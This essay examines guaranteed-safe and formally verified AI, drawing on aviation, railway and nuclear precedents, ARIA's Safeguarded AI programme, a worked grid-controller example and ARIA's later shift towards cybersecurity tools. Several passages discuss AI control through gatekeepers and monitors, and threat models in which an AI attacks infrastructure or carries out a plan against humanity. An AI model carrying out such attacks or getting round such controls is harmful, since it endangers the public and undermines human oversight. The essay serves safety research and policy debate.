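Aircraft designers can list dangerous functions because they decide what each computer on the aircraft does. They sometimes misjudge how dangerous a function is. Boeing listed MCAS, for example, but rated its unwanted activation as major when it could be catastrophic.

A general-purpose AI model has no fixed function. The same model can plan a holiday or a repair at a power station. A regulator could classify the use instead of the model, as the FAA does with tablets. That would work for a power company that reports how it uses the model, but not for a user who has no reason to report their use.

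A product's use can also change while the product stays the same. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) points out that anyone can make an advisory AI tool control a robot by repeatedly asking it what the robot should do next and sending the robot its answers. An airline could not easily do this unnoticed, because regulators approve the equipment in a cockpit, but nobody inspects every machine that a customer might connect to an AI service.

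Which uses count as critical can also depend on whether the aim is to prevent accidents or to protect attractive targets, and the three industries have much more practice with accidents. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) would start by securing nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Engineers doing an ordinary hazard analysis might give a chip factory's scheduling program a low grade, because a bug in it would mostly delay deliveries. Tegmark and Omohundro rank the factory highly because control of chip production could limit how fast AI advances.

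### Finding customers

Airlines have to buy certified flight controls, which gives suppliers dependable demand. Selling a guarantee that buyers can do without is riskier, as Digital's cancelled security kernel suggests. Even a requirement to buy may not keep suppliers in a market, since nuclear suppliers left while their customers still needed qualified equipment.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out to find buyers who would want guarantees for commercial reasons. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, looked for applications with these features:

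- Scientists understand the process well, and small errors in measurement do not make it unpredictable.
- Operators already have a working method, so researchers can compare the new system with it.
- Doubts about reliability are keeping AI out.
- Better control on a large scale would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

The candidate uses for verified AI included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Operators could earn money from a guarantee if it let them use an AI that saved fuel or stock. American nuclear plants modernised their turbine controls before their reactor protection partly for a similar financial reason.

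Dalrymple expected the objection that the economy "would only adopt mainstream AI instead". The programme planned to answer it with an organisation that kept a verified system in everyday use. That test is demanding, and better than a laboratory demonstration. Ammann still treats demonstrations on important real systems as a goal in *Safeguarded AI*, a revised thesis from May 2026.

Buyers might lose interest in verified AI if unverified AI ran similar systems for years without a serious accident. Proofs might also become cheap enough for ordinary software, as Kleppmann predicts, so that verified programs were no longer a niche product. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that AI's success rate on one kind of program verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. Wider use of proofs would be good for safety, but it would do little for chatbots, because the difficulty there is knowing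 what to prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guarantees could avoid much of the usual "safety tax", the extra cost that tempts developers to cut corners. A company has to repeat a thorough set of tests for each new AI system, but it could reuse specifications and verification tools. Railway signalling partly supports this argument. Suppliers have spread the cost of the B method over many metro lines, but they still have to pay to adapt an interlocking to each country's rules. Similarly, verified AI would probably have tools that transfer easily but a world model that needs new work for each grid or factory.

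### How far proof can reach

Railway engineers could rely on proof because they kept the safety function small. The debate about guaranteed safe AI is largely about how far proof can go beyond such cases.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that verification can go very far. Even a small language model has a few billion numerical weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Guaranteed safe AI can avoid some of this difficulty by checking the AI's outputs against a world model, but then somebody has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, and would rather see researchers study the threats directly. Other critics make the broader point that proofs are about symbols, and that no complex machine in the physical world has been proved never to hurt anyone.

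Supporters reply that a world model can be reliable without being exact. Suppose a train travelling at 20 metres per second can stop in 200 metres on dry rails. The engineers don't know exactly how well it will brake on wet rails, so their world model assumes only that the deceleration will be at least 0.5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is then at most

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 0.5) = 400 metres

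A program that always leaves 400 metres is safe in both conditions, as long as the deceleration never falls below 0.5. But trains must then run farther apart, so the line carries fewer of them.

This is a good answer to the demand for a perfect model, but in less orderly settings the safety margin can leave no useful performance. A cautious model of someone reading a chatbot's advice would have to allow for almost any reaction, so hardly any advice would pass. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read such beliefs from a large model.

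A specification for a whole system may be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can define exactly what it means for a camera system to recognise one. But proving that the car meets its specification still requires some limit on how often the camera misses people, and aviation and railway engineers lack this kind of evidence too.

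Dalrymple and colleagues also argue from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade. The comparison is encouraging, but bridge engineers mostly relied on calculations, tests and generous margins, so it supports careful modelling more than it supports proof.

They also argue that an AI would need an accurate picture of the world to reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity, so if such an AI is possible, people should be able to create world models accurate enough to check it. A critic might doubt that this follows, because attack and defence need different knowledge. An attacker needs one plan that works, while a world model used to check the AI has to be right about every plan the AI might propose. For example, an AI could break into a water company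 through a single software flaw while knowing very little else about the company.

### Guarantees under attack

In DARPA's trials, hackers failed to break out of the quadcopter's unverified partition, which is the best evidence that a guarantee can withstand hostile software. At Davis-Besse and on the Cambrian line, the weak point was a display that people relied on.

A seat-back screen can malfunction, but unlike an attacker, it does not try another way into critical systems when the first one fails. This difference affects the probability of failure as well as the engineering. A 32-bit check code misses only about one in 4.3 billion random changes to a message, but an attacker who knows how the code works can calculate the right value for a false message. Railways add a secret key for this reason. Similarly, a program that fails once in a billion hours of normal flight may fail every time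 an attacker supplies the input that triggers the fault.

Proof has an advantage over testing when a system faces a skilled adversary. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such an adversary may find an input that the testers missed, but has to attack a proof through its assumptions. They note that attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Attackers could also target sensors and staff.

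Dalrymple's 2024 thesis initially focused the programme's safety specifications on harm from within the verified system and left most outside threats out of scope. This is close to how aviation treats a flight-control computer, and it leaves open what happens when a capable outside system tries to make the computer fail.

The physical separation that protected older infrastructure has also weakened. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, explains that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once had dedicated wires. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections. A firewall has a much clearer specification than an AI assistant, so it is one of the more promising places to apply proof. But it cannot stop an authorised employee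 from sending a bad command on an AI's advice.

### Harm that bypasses the certified systems

Suppose a share s of all the expected harm passes through the listed uses, and the guarantees prevent a fraction e of that share. The fraction of harm that remains is

1 − s × e

Flight safety is a favourable case, because a software fault can hardly bring down an airliner without affecting a critical system. If 95% of the harm passes through critical systems and guarantees prevent 99% of that, about 6% of the total remains. If only 30% of the harm from AI passes through the listed uses, the same guarantees leave about 70% of it, and making them a thousand times more reliable would barely reduce that figure.

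These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured s for AI, although the safety case for a niche depends on it more than on any other number. Critics complain that advocates of guaranteed safe AI use closed, well-understood systems to show that it is feasible, but open-ended dangers to show that it is important. The complaint is fair wherever the two sets of cases do not overlap, since a proof about a railway junction, for example, gives little assurance about an AI that manipulates people.

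Tegmark and Omohundro discuss an attack in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, spreads the virus with drones and publicises the attack with AI on social media. They would put a check at every stage: the design program, the chips it runs on, the factories that make the chips, the DNA machine, the drones and the social media accounts. If verified AI were confined to critical uses, it might cover only the DNA machine.

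One check could be enough if the group had no other way to get the DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues think a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens would be a fairly easy early project. However, a new virus would not be on the list of blocked pathogens, and Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving arbitrary DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Supporters answer that a machine could block anything it could not show to be harmless, though this would block some useful medicines too. The group could also look for an older machine without the check.

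The better argument for confining verified AI to critical uses is that many narrow guarantees could together provide substantial protection. An AI can do physical damage only by acting through something, such as a power grid, a laboratory or a factory. Dalrymple and colleagues think that weaknesses in critical infrastructure may be one of the largest sources of catastrophic risk. If they are right, protecting the likely targets would raise s considerably, even if the attacking AI remained unverified.

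Protecting critical systems would do little against fraud and political manipulation, which act on people, because nobody can write a specification for a person. Attackers can also move to unprotected targets, so securing a power grid may shift some of the harm to a hospital. The three industries offer little guidance on this second problem, because hazards such as metal fatigue do not move to other aircraft when one is strengthened.

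Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on the safety of general AI. Ordinary programs will not match machine learning at the tasks it does best, so companies will keep using it for those tasks, and someone has to deal with the remaining risks.

Tegmark and Omohundro would remove the unverified market. All sufficiently powerful hardware would run only code that came with a proof that it met the required standard. They expect that most of this code would not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. Their approach would address much more of the harm than confining verified AI to critical uses could. But it would need every major chip maker and government to cooperate, along with specifications for dangers that nobody yet knows how to define. The main attraction of confining verified AI to critical uses is that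 it needs far less agreement.

### A verified grid controller and an ordinary assistant

Suppose a town never uses more than 150 megawatts (MW) of electricity. Two power lines can each bring in 100 MW, and a local gas plant can produce 60 MW. A verified AI controller decides every five minutes how much each should supply. Its specification has two rules:

- Never plan to put more than 100 MW on either line.
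- Never cut off customers unless there is no other way to obey the first rule.

The world model assumes that demand stays at or below 150 MW and that at most one of the three sources is out of service. If a line is out, the other line and the gas plant can supply 160 MW. If the gas plant is out, the two lines can supply 200 MW. So while the assumptions hold, the controller can always meet demand safely, and a proof shows that it does.

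The power company's planners also use an ordinary AI assistant. It forecasts demand, drafts repair schedules and answers questions. It runs on the office network and has no connection to the controller.

| What goes wrong | What happens | Does the guarantee prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's AI proposes 110 MW on one line | The verifier rejects the plan, and a backup plan takes over | Yes |
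| The assistant forecasts 120 MW, but demand reaches 145 MW | The controller copes, because the proof covers any demand up to 150 MW | Yes |
| The assistant floods the office network with traffic | The controller keeps working | Yes, if the networks are really separate |
| The assistant schedules repairs to a line and the gas plant on the same day, and the staff approve | Only 100 MW is available, so the controller may have to cut off 50 MW of demand | No, but it protects the remaining line |
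| The assistant tells an engineer that a line can carry 120 MW, and the engineer puts this in the world model | The proof succeeds, and the line overheats | No |
| An attacker uses a similar assistant to switch on 20,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each | Demand can reach 290 MW, but the three sources supply only 260 MW | No, though the controller can limit the damage |
| A criminal uses the assistant to defraud pensioners | The controller is unaffected | No |

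The repair schedule shows how a system can satisfy its specification while people lose power. Ammann's example specification limits the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. If the controller did nothing on the day of the repairs, the remaining line would overload and the whole town might lose power. Cutting off a third of the demand is better than that, so the controller satisfies the specification.

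The company could fix this one quite easily by having a simple program reject any schedule that takes two sources out of service at once. The wrong line rating is harder to fix, because someone has to measure the real line or check the manufacturer's records. It resembles the wrong weight that the Emirates pilots entered at Melbourne. The car chargers are harder still, because they belong to thousands of customers and the grid company cannot require the chargers' makers to verify anything.

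Even without an attack, small doubts about the world model accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is safe according to the model will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

The controller makes 105,120 decisions a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only about a 90% chance of a year without a violation. The real chance could be much higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm. The operators could verify the controller for one day at a time, which raises the guaranteed chance to 99.97% for each day. Over 365 days, that still compounds to 90% unless they find and correct errors along the way. A monitor that compares the model's predictions with the real grid would help them do that.

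The backup also matters. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state when the world model proves wrong. A train can do this by braking. The grid controller can cut off customers, which protects the equipment but may endanger someone who depends on a medical device at home.

### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA's programme originally aimed for much more than a niche. Its 2024 thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-based safeguard that would let another AI act only within agreed limits and back its decisions with checkable proofs. Narrow applications such as grid control were meant to show that this worked. Dalrymple hoped the major developers would then agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, until defences against rogue AI were good enough to lift the restriction.

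The thesis describes the choice as a game between two developers. Each can build mainstream AI or accept the restriction. A developer who accepts it earns only a share a of unrestricted AI's value each year for T years, and the full value afterwards. With future income discounted by 5.33% a year, the share of the total value that the developer keeps is

K = a × (1 − g^T) + g^T, where g = 1/1.0533

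| Case in the 2024 thesis | Years of restriction | Value kept each year | Total value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people saw guarantees at the time | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| How they might see them after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| The real prospects after a successful programme | 10 | 17% | 66% |

In the last two cases, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to accept the restriction if it expects the other to do the same. The length of the restriction matters more than the income earned during it. With a ten-year restriction, raising the yearly share from 3% to 17% increases the total only from 61% to 66%. A profitable niche would therefore do little by itself to persuade developers to cooperate. It would also not prevent accidents with mainstream AI if the other developer kept building it.

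The plan changed in November 2025, when ARIA ended its search for a team for the machine-learning strand. The strand was meant to adapt frontier models to build world models, find proofs and train controllers that were easy to verify. Dalrymple told ARIA that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so ordinary progress would probably supply many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop. The programme was also more likely than not to finish the selection without choosing a team.

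Ammann's 2026 thesis completed the change:

| | 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A major project at a single institution | Cancelled, with its £18 million moved to tools |
| Main aim | Consensus on using powerful AI only through gatekeepers | Making society more resilient |
| First application | To be chosen from areas such as grids and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |
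| Users of the tools | Human experts with AI assistants | Mainly large groups of AI agents, with people reviewing their work |

Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become "less likely". Control of physical systems remains a later goal. It would use a main controller, a monitor and a backup, and engineers would certify all three together.

ARIA moved the money to verification tools because general AI had improved so quickly, so the cancellation is not evidence that verification failed. It does count against the idea that verified AI needs its own specialised models, and a niche would be cheaper to supply without them. The lower hopes for agreement are a bigger problem for anyone who saw the niche as a first step towards guarantees for all powerful AI.

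Starting with cybersecurity also changes the niche's purpose. In 2024 the guarantee was mainly meant to control the AI inside a critical system. A verified firewall or operating system instead protects critical systems from AI outside them, the problem aviation's precedent handles least well. Specifications for such software are comparatively clear, and DARPA's trials suggest the approach works against skilled attackers.

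Confining verified AI to critical uses still leaves unverified AI free to do anything that does not involve breaking into a protected system. Ammann lists as an open question whether researchers should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The answer matters much more for an unprotected hospital, charger network or bank customer than for a verified firewall.
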